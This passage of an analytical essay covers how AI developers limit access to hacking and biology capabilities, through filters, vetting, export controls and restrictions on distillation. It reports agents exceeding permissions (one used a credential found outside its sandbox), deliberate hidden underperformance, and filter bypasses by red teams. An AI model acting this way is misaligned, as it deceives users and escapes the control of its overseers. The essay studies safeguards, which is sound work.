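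The fallback also can't improve much without defeating its purpose. Help Net Security reports that in November, Fable 5.2 was still passing blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although blocked biology requests now went to the newer Opus 5. Opus 5.5 would have been a much stronger fallback for cybersecurity, but with its safeguards off, it rediscovered 81.3% of known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1. So the hacking help available to the public has stayed at the level of an older model while the restricted version has improved.

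Limiting the public version weakens one argument for wide release. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use, with safeguards*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks welcomes the launch because a capability that only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle" for the industry. But most defenders still lack that capability. The public version is much better at programming, which helps them fix code, but they get an older model for attacking their own systems to find weaknesses.

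Fable and Mythos perform close to equally outside the filtered fields. Anthropic publishes most of its 5.2 results only for Fable and adds a Mythos score where the filters make a difference. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap is small, as expected for models with identical weights, and it shows that the filters rarely interrupt this kind of research.

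### How often the filters interfere

At the June launch, Anthropic said the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. It had made them strict so that it could release the model sooner, and it acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests.

The average hides large differences between users. A lawyer might never trigger the filter, while a biologist would trigger it constantly, because Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, whatever their purpose. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it widened the filter because it was no longer sure that this was enough.

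One of its tests shows why drawing a narrower line is hard. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imagined engineered fungus. With help from Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed every specialist team. Six teams are too few to prove much, but if the model can replace years of specialist training in protecting crops, it can probably do something similar for someone who wants to destroy them.

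Later versions have interfered less. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's apps. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks alone can't confirm this, because the easiest way to reduce blocks is to let more requests through, including harmful ones. Checking the claim requires measuring both how many harmful requests the filter catches and how many harmless ones it stops.

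### An example with error rates

Suppose that 1,000 of every 1 million sessions are harmful. A filter catches 99% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the rest.

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful sessions | 990 | 10 |
| 999,000 harmless sessions | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The filter stops 50,940 sessions, and only about one in 51 is harmful. Harmless sessions are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces far more stopped sessions than a high detection rate among the harmful ones. Cutting the false alarms by 55% would still leave about 22,500, and about one stopped session in 24 would be harmful.

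With these numbers, a developer would be wrong to treat a block as evidence of guilt. If the developer closed every account that triggered the filter, it would lose tens of thousands of honest customers to remove fewer than a thousand dishonest ones. Passing the request to an older model is sensible because honest users still get an answer that is only slightly worse.

The ten harmful sessions that get through are harder to assess because the harm depends on their subject. Ten more fraudulent emails would hardly matter, but ten people getting expert help with a pandemic virus might matter more than everything else the filter does. Suppose the developer could catch 99.9% of harmful sessions by blocking 20% of harmless ones. The filter would then stop nine more harmful sessions and 149,850 more harmless ones, or 16,650 harmless sessions for each additional harmful one. That would be far too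 many for fraud but possibly acceptable for pandemics, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each field.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next, but attackers also learn from each failure. Counting each person's blocked requests is the best protection against this, because someone who keeps failing will accumulate many of them.

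### How the filters have held up

Testers have found ways past Fable's filters, but so far these have taken a lot of work or only partly succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. Another group, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting a method that had worked on an earlier version of the filters, and got a Claude model with very similar safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

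Anthropic's more favourable evidence includes a public competition in which people made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. Two attempts succeeded at individual tasks, both among the simpler ones. But the contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which serious criminals would want to do. They were also attacking Opus 4.8, which had similar filters, rather than Fable. A few days of work by AISI's experts is probably more informative than the competition.

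Anthropic compared how often an automated attacker could get simple hacking tasks done with different models. The attacker succeeded in 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. It could restart or rewind, so this test was tougher than the competition in that respect.

Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best testers, but it doesn't claim that they are unbreakable. It plans to repair them quickly if someone publishes a universal bypass. A delay of a few days gives a host time to spot the attack and close the gap.

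### Keeping customers' data

Repairs depend on Anthropic noticing the attack, which is one reason it began keeping traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days. The rule also covers traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

This was a serious change for many businesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers pushed back, and that Anthropic responded in September with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitors check prompts and answers for misuse,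 but the data stays on the customer's infrastructure.

In November the system was still in private testing with companies such as Salesforce and Stripe. Eligible customers who hadn't yet adopted it could keep using the models with no data retention. This exception poses fairly little risk of misuse, since established companies are unlikely to be planning cyberattacks. Loss of control is a greater concern, because an agent can overstep its limits as easily at these companies as anywhere else, and Anthropic would have no records to help it reconstruct what happened.

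### The hidden limit on building rival models

One of Fable 5's limits was originally hidden from users. When someone asked for help developing a frontier language model, Fable would answer less effectively than it could, without telling them. Anthropic listed several methods for this in its original wording, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, including altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

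Anthropic said it worried that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most likely to ignore the ban.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. According to Fortune (2026), they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. A researcher whose experiment fails needs to know whether the idea was bad or the assistant was holding back. Hiding the limit had a security advantage, since an open refusal reveals where the filter is and lets people probe it. But it also meant that Anthropic was deliberately making its model underperform while appearing to cooperate, which is what safety testers fear a misaligned model will do.

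Jeremy Howard objected to the limit itself. In a comment quoted in another Fortune (2026) article, he argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everybody else have it. This would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would also help the others catch up, and Anthropic considers some of them more dangerous than itself.

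Anthropic gave way on the secrecy within days. By 11 June it had changed the safeguard so that users could see when a flagged request went to an Opus model, as with requests about hacking or biology. The limit on helping rivals remained. With version 5.2, Anthropic also held back some AI research skills during training, so part of the restriction is now in the model itself.

The limit may also help against loss of control. Anthropic recognises that releasing Fable to everyone created a risk that Mythos Preview hadn't posed. A misaligned model could undermine research at another AI company, where Anthropic is far less able to monitor it. Sending such research to an older model makes Fable less useful to these companies, and so less likely to be in a position to undermine their work.

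Still, a company has an obvious commercial interest in keeping competitors from using its best product, whatever its other reasons for doing so. Shevlane anticipated this problem in 2022 and suggested that governments set standards for what developers may offer and to whom, or that an independent body decide for many models at once. In this case, outsiders could object only because Anthropic had voluntarily published a document describing the hidden limit.

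### Leaving the knowledge out

A filter around a model offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself could still work after release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether keeping a subject out of a model's training data would keep the model ignorant of it.

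Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them removed text on topics related to biological weapons from the training data. They flagged documents using a list of telltale terms, and in some versions then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. The filtered models knew little about the removed topics but did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

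The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The models substantially resisted this over 10,000 training steps. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. O'Brien and his co-authors put the improvement at more than tenfold.

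But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was given to them, for instance through a search tool, and an agent with internet access can look up much of what was left out of its training data. The method therefore protects best where the dangerous information is hard to find, or where using it takes an understanding that can't be picked up from a few pages. The tests also measured only general knowledge related to biological threats, because it would be irresponsible to test whether a model can help build a weapon by having people build one. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model may work out more from whatever text the filter misses.

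*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Igor Shilov and colleagues, addresses dangerous text that filters miss. Its method reserves some of a model's parameters for a dangerous subject and lets text labelled as belonging to that subject change only those parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Shilov's group used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed biology with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

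If this worked for large models, a developer might produce both versions in one training run. Vetted biologists would use the complete model, and everyone else would get one without the reserved parameters, perhaps even as a download. That separation would be much firmer than Fable's, because a user who got past every filter would still be using a model that lacked the dangerous knowledge. But a model trained on Wikipedia is far less capable than a frontier agent, and the public version would be worse at answering biologists' ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones.

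Hacking skill is harder to leave out of a model than knowledge of virology, because a good programmer has to understand how code fails, and the same understanding helps to break it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. It still gave the model a filter that sends suspicious exchanges to Opus 4.8, so it evidently didn't think the omission was enough.

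Some biological skills may also develop without specific training. Anthropic never explicitly trained Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, but they beat specialised protein models at it. The Mythos-class models' training data presumably included plenty of biology, so the result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*. But it suggests that removing only the dangerous tasks from training, while keeping general biology, may achieve little.

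### When long independent work is the product

All of these methods work only for subjects that the developer can withhold without making the product much less useful. Few customers need exploits or viruses, and a company can divert 5% of sessions and still have an excellent product. But the skills that would help a system escape its operators are mostly general ones that customers pay for, such as planning a long project, using computers and recovering from mistakes.

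Anthropic advertises that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable had changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A filter that sent long tasks to Opus 4.8 would remove the main reason to buy Fable. The public version therefore keeps its full ability to do long, complex tasks, and Anthropic can restrict that ability only by limiting how independently the agent works, which has commercial costs.

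A defender of filtering could reply that a dangerous project usually needs a restricted skill at some point. An agent trying to break out of a well-built container has to find and exploit a flaw, and the probe reads Fable's activations whether a person or the agent chose the goal. This is an advantage because one filter then works against both misuse and loss of control. In Anthropic's test with the Chrome flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

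However, the filters took 27 turns on average to flag those attempts, even though nobody was trying to disguise the work. More importantly, an agent often doesn't need to hack anything to exceed its permissions. In the typical case from Anthropic's Siren test, an agent on a maintenance task found a credential outside its sandbox and ran a command with it. This was ordinary system administration, and it was wrong only because nobody had given the agent permission. A filter can't detect that from the subject of the request. It would need information about what the operator had allowed, which differs for every customer.

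Some misuse is equally hard to recognise by topic. Running a large fraud, for example, takes emails, bookkeeping and customer service. Anthropic's reviewers did see Mythos 5 handle one such case well, when a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones amounted to together. It could do so because all the requests were in one conversation. If someone divided them among several accounts, only monitoring across accounts could connect them.

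Filters also depend on the model staying where the developer put it. Shevlane wanted to stop people from modifying or reproducing a model, but if an agent copied its own weights to another server, the copy would run without the filters, just as a stolen copy would. To meet his second requirement, the developer therefore has to secure the weights against the model as well as against outsiders.

A developer can sometimes sell the results of a powerful model without selling control of it. Shevlane described an early example in which a programmer put GPT-3 behind a fixed prompt so that users could ask it only about mathematics. Anthropic now does something similar with hacking skills. Business customers outside its verification programme can't give Mythos 5.2 their own instructions for a cyberattack, but they can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether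 someone has fixed them.

This works because the developer can define the job of looking for flaws beforehand. But a customer who wants an agent to run a project for a week usually can't list the steps in advance, and a product flexible enough to handle whatever came up would again be a general agent.

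## Limiting who gets the full system

Some customers can't do their work with a filtered model or a fixed product. For example, a company might have a power station owner's permission to break into the station's network and show how a criminal would do it. The company needs the hacking skills that Fable's filters remove, and a fixed product won't work because the company can't list its steps in advance. A developer can give the full model only to such companies, but then somebody has to decide who qualifies.

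### Why defenders might go first

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software, so a model that finds them helps both. If both got it on the same day, attackers would often win, because repairs take longer than break-ins. *Differential access* means giving defenders the ability earlier, or in a stronger form. Once they have repaired a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, even with a model that could have found it. Withholding the model from defenders too might leave them worse off, because a hostile state could steal or build a similar one and use it on people who had no chance to prepare.

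OpenAI tried a simpler kind of staged release in 2019. It first published only the smallest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model in November. Researchers used the time to study the model, but readers had nothing like a security update to protect them once the full model came out. A head start is more useful for software flaws, because developers can fix them permanently.

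Developers can choose among three approaches to differential access, depending mainly on how dangerous the model's hacking skills are.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The skills are modest, or open models already match them | Everyone, perhaps with subsidies for important defenders | Nobody oversees how people use it |
| Manage access | The risk is medium or high | Trusted defenders get more of the model's abilities than the public | Vetting is slow and favours large organisations |
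| Deny by default | The model would give petty criminals the abilities of a state, or find flaws too fast for anyone to handle | A few closely monitored defenders or, at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Most defenders remain exposed |

A developer can grade each of the model's hacking skills on a scale from no ability to that of a well-resourced state, and go by the highest grade, since an attacker will use whatever the model does best. The developer also has to judge which defenders should get the model. A good candidate protects many people and can keep the model from being stolen, but many important organisations can't keep it secure. A water company may serve a whole city and have nobody able to use or guard such a model. Giving the model to the firm that writes its software would probably protect the city better.

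### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began close to the strictest approach. In April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners for Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for their use and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public.

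In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Simon Willison (2026) notes that a company advertises its product by calling it too dangerous to sell, but he thinks Anthropic's caution was justified. He quotes Anthropic's comparison of how often two models turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The older Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Willison also checked Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Public records showed a recent repair in the middle of code about that old.

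By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to around 200.

The 10,000 is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, and volunteers do much of this work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports in April, according to a comment Willison quotes.

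If maintainers could fix 400 flaws a week (an invented figure), 10,000 would take them 25 weeks, or nearly six months. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models in six to twelve months. Giving the model to twice as many people who only look for flaws would lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws, which attackers would want to steal. A head start therefore helps most when it goes to people who can make repairs. Anthropic says it is gradually moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

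In June, two hundred organisations had the most advanced tools. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need them, so at most about one in a thousand had access.

### From a partner list to an application form

At first Anthropic had no public procedure for joining. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months privately lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic replaced this informal process with published rules, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

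| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Simulated attacks with permission, writing exploits | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
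| Who reviews applications | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier. Since November, all three tiers have included Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher with a passport and a phone camera may now get the model for defensive work in two days, whereas in April only about 50 organisations worldwide had its predecessor. Mythos 5.2 is also cheaper, at $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out.

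Applicants for Defense Access must prove who they are and describe their security work. Red teams, which carry out simulated attacks, have to prove more. A company's in-house red team needs evidence of a serious security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and evidence of its skill, such as a published talk. Anthropic also requires someone with authority over the target to approve each test in advance.

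None of this reveals what an applicant intends. A skilled tester with a clean record who planned to rob a bank would pass, so Anthropic also relies on stored records, a ban on certain requests at every tier, and the right to withdraw access at any time. Thieves might find it easier to steal an approved customer's account than to apply, so Anthropic requires customers to frequently replace the digital keys that programs use to log in. From 15 December 2026, it bars long-lived keys even in the lowest tier.

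The rules still leave out many people with good reasons to want the model. Individuals can't get permission to write exploits, however skilled they are. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation must have existed for at least a year and employ two certified testers. A European grid operator that wants the top tier must pass a review involving the American government. Even an approved security firm can't yet sell a product that lets its own customers prompt the model. A small hospital with no security staff could apply for access, but nobody there would know how to use it.

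Approval covers only hacking. Biologists apply to a separate programme, and a security tester who asks about biological viruses is still subject to the usual filter. Anthropic can therefore give a customer access to one dangerous skill without giving access to all of them, even though every customer uses the same weights.

Vetting does much less to prevent loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute would pass almost any background check, yet Mythos 5 acted against outsiders during the institute's tests. The danger came from what the model could reach. Anthropic's two higher tiers address this by requiring controls on outgoing network traffic. Defense Access, which will probably have by far the most users, has no such requirement, though its users work with more of the safeguards switched on.

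### OpenAI's version

OpenAI used the same basic arrangement before GPT-6 Astra. Axios reports that the company vetted security researchers and gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. With Astra, OpenAI also staggered access, giving selected organisations the model a few days before paying customers were due to get it. Only the alpha testers got its full hacking abilities.

Although a few days is long enough to notice that a service is failing, software around the world takes far longer to fix. Most of the protection against misuse therefore had to come from limiting the system's hacking abilities, which OpenAI could keep doing after the public launch.

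OpenAI also has a separate model for penetration testers, GPT-6 Cyber, while Anthropic changes the safeguards around a single model. A separate model may be better at penetration testing, and because most customers never send requests to it, bypassing a filter on the public model wouldn't expose it. But the company must then guard a second set of dangerous weights.

Under either arrangement, a private company chooses which security firms may use the best tools. Axios notes that AI companies can profit from their models' hacking skills while keeping those skills from criminals, and suggests watching whether firms with access build products that others can't match. Such an advantage would be a commercial form of the concentration of power that Howard feared, and would give rejected applicants a reason to complain to the government. In June 2026 the government intervened for a different reason.

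### June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), the order made this review voluntary and explicitly rejected licensing. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.

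On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban also covered the company's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

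Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Asking people to prove their citizenship at login would have solved only part of the problem. As Greenberg Traurig points out, companies also build models into internal tools and agents, which pass on requests automatically. Anthropic might know which company sent a request without knowing which employee prompted it.

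The dispute began when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending itself, so its tests deserve some caution. But O'Brien quotes the Stanford security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, as saying that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

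On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. They reportedly numbered about 100 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Glasswing's international partners had to wait, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved each customer individually. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company limited the launch at the government's request but doesn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, partly because it keeps good tools from defenders.

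The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

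### Who decides, and how finely

In June, the companies chose their customers only until the government objected. The review process was officially voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to a list of approved customers two weeks after officials had forced a competitor's models offline, so it is hard to say how free that choice was. O'Brien quotes the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, who complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with no law or oversight. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

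The events also show which distinctions a host can make. Anthropic could turn off two models and leave the others running. It had a record of its business customers, so it could turn one of the two back on for about 100 named organisations. It could not separate Americans from foreigners, because it did not have a record of everyone's citizenship.

Anthropic's new verification programme would help only a little if the government issued the same order again. Individual applicants can prove who they are with a driving licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship. For organisations, Anthropic verifies the business and the person applying, but a colleague who uses the model later may be of any nationality. Developers would have to collect much more information about ordinary users to obey such an order precisely.

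A narrow restriction can also fail to keep people from the ability it targets. The government had restricted two products, but if Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted the help that worried the government could still have gotten it from Opus 4.8 or another company's model.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. That order is reasonable if the main worry is misuse, since a hundred known organisations that defend infrastructure may be safer customers than hundreds of millions of strangers. It makes less sense as protection against loss of control, because a model with fewer safeguards can overstep its instructions whoever is using it.

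### Sharing results and keeping the model

A developer can also keep a model to itself and share only its output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users direct a model themselves, and that a customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to misuse the model.

Since August, Claude Security has scanned business customers' code with a Mythos model. Each finding includes severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own products. Under the verification programme, an approved firm can also run Claude on a client's behalf, provided its staff review whatever the client receives.

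This could help many of the people vetting leaves out. A small hospital with no security staff could buy a scan, or rely on a supplier that had bought one, but it would still need someone to install the repairs.

But results can also be dangerous. A list of flaws in a hospital's software would be very useful to someone attacking the hospital. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that customers own, but companies run a lot of open-source code that anyone can copy and submit as their own. Attackers can even study a patch to learn where to look on machines whose owners haven't installed it yet.

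Mathematics has fewer such problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Readers can use a theorem without access to the model. But a mathematician who needs a particular result won't find it there unless OpenAI happened to choose that problem.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much paid work could take this form, because each of its projects starts with a client's brief and ends with finished work. Fable 5.2 completed about two fifths of the projects acceptably, and in principle Anthropic could have sold that work without letting any client use the model. However, the index covers only part of remote work.

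But a client who can write any brief is in effect prompting the model. Someone could order a program that maps a company's network and use it to plan a break-in. Keeping the model in-house therefore gives little protection by itself. The developer also has to limit which jobs it accepts, or inspect them. It has more time to do this than a chat service, because a client who expects to wait days for a finished project won't mind if someone spends an hour reading the brief.

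Some work is urgent or has to stay on the customer's premises. Defending a network during an attack requires constant decisions on live systems, and an agent that runs part of a business needs authority to act. A developer could do such work for the customer, but only if its model had extensive permissions in the customer's systems.

For narrower jobs, selling results also reduces the danger of losing control of the model. Far fewer people set its permissions, and they can set them once for a single task. But a misaligned model could still hide a new flaw in a patch, and a tired reviewer might approve it. The developer also still runs the full model on its own computers, where customers and outside researchers can't see what it does.

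### Access tiers run by regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of the rules described so far. Toh and Jain would give the job to public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, which would sort every AI system into one of three tiers:

- AI for Learning: deliberately limited systems for students and the public, which people may use anonymously and usually download.
- AI for Exploration: stronger systems for researchers and businesses, with registration and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises.
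- Full-Scale Frontier AI: the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use, for approved purposes, on servers that keep complete records.

The regulator would look at a system's capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer couldn't put a frontier model in the lowest tier by calling it educational. Good safeguards could widen access within a tier, but they wouldn't move the system to a lower one.

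If applied strictly, these rules would probably take Fable 5.2 away from the public. It would belong in the top tier because it is one of the most capable models on sale and can direct other agents for days, even though its filters block most help with hacking. Millions of people would lose a programming assistant because of abilities they mostly can't use.

However, the proposal covers autonomy, which Anthropic's tiers do not. Anthropic vets people who want access to hacking or biology capabilities, but lets any paying customer leave an agent working alone. Toh and Jain would restrict a system for its autonomy even if its other skills were modest, which makes their scheme better suited to preventing loss of control.

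Published criteria would also have helped in June, when Anthropic received a letter with no details of the security concern. Under this scheme, a developer would know what evidence it had to supply and who would judge it. A regulator would need many skilled staff, though. Anthropic says its reviews for Red Team Access, just one tier of one company's programme, are already taking longer than the promised two weeks because so many organisations have applied.

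National regulators can decide only for their own countries, so Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers communicate online. The Task Force can't force companies to follow its standards, but they do because a product that ignored them wouldn't work with the rest of the internet. A developer that ignored access tiers would still have a working product, and might well gain the customers that other developers had turned away.

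## How long limits on access last

A developer that restricts access to a model withholds its abilities only until someone else offers them. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai had a new model, GLM-5.3, that scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this score beat those of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use the model. By mid-October anyone could download it. The fourth premise of the case against separation is that this will keep happening, so a limit on access only postpones the risk. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in the meantime.

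### Four ways around a restriction

| Route | What the newcomer needs | Does it work on an unreleased model? | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Researchers, data, a very large computer | Yes, since the newcomer builds its own | Scarce chips, secret methods |
| Falling cost | Time | Yes | Very little |
| Distillation | A great many of the model's answers | No | Detection, hidden reasoning |
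| Theft of the weights | A way into the developer's systems, then hardware | Yes | Security |

Falling costs make the other routes easier, because a project that only three companies can afford this year may be affordable for thirty in a few years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the fall to two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 each year. That fits one of the paper's examples, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

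The same improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. It also lets a given budget buy better performance, which they call the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they stay ahead and usually reach each new ability first. Their lead grows if they also raise their budgets faster than everyone else, as they have in the past.

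The access effect matters most for misuse, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the crime, and each year more people can get one. The performance effect matters most for loss of control. Pilz and colleagues list evading human control among the abilities that will probably appear first at the developers who spend the most, so a company could face that danger years before its rivals. The access effect would add to the danger later, when less careful operators could run similar systems.

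### What a task costs after two years

Training costs limit who can build a model, but most people only want to use one. Suppose the price of having an AI do a particular task falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A task that costs $1 million today would cost $100,000 to $200,000 after one year and $10,000 to $40,000 after two. A small criminal gang could then pay for a task that only a government or a large company would have paid for two years earlier.

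Recent prices suggest that such a fall is possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. If prices kept falling at that rate, they would drop about 15-fold in a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are list prices from competing companies, though, and a company can set a low price to attract customers. They also leave out the attacker's own time, which may soon be the larger expense.

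When a model becomes cheaper to run, its developer can also lose control over who uses it. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 result that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year earlier or less.

### Copying and stealing

Anthropic says people distil Claude on an industrial scale and the copies can have its abilities without its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that techniques Anthropic used in Fable 5.2 reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. A distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many attempts to gather the same amount. Anthropic also stops programmers from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation, a method distillers had used to draw out its reasoning.

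How much these defences slow competitors depends on how much of their progress came from copying, which is disputed. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations against Chinese companies after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and hinted at sanctions. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, then signed a letter against restricting open models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for that model's results, which is that Z.ai has built language models since 2021 and is very good at it.

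Data from Epoch AI suggest that followers catch up surprisingly quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general ability less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly an eleventh of the training computation. At the pace of improvement that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, better methods alone would have taken more than two and a half years to make up that difference in computation. Methods for language models may improve much faster, or copying may have helped. Epoch also calls its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative, so the actual difference may be smaller.

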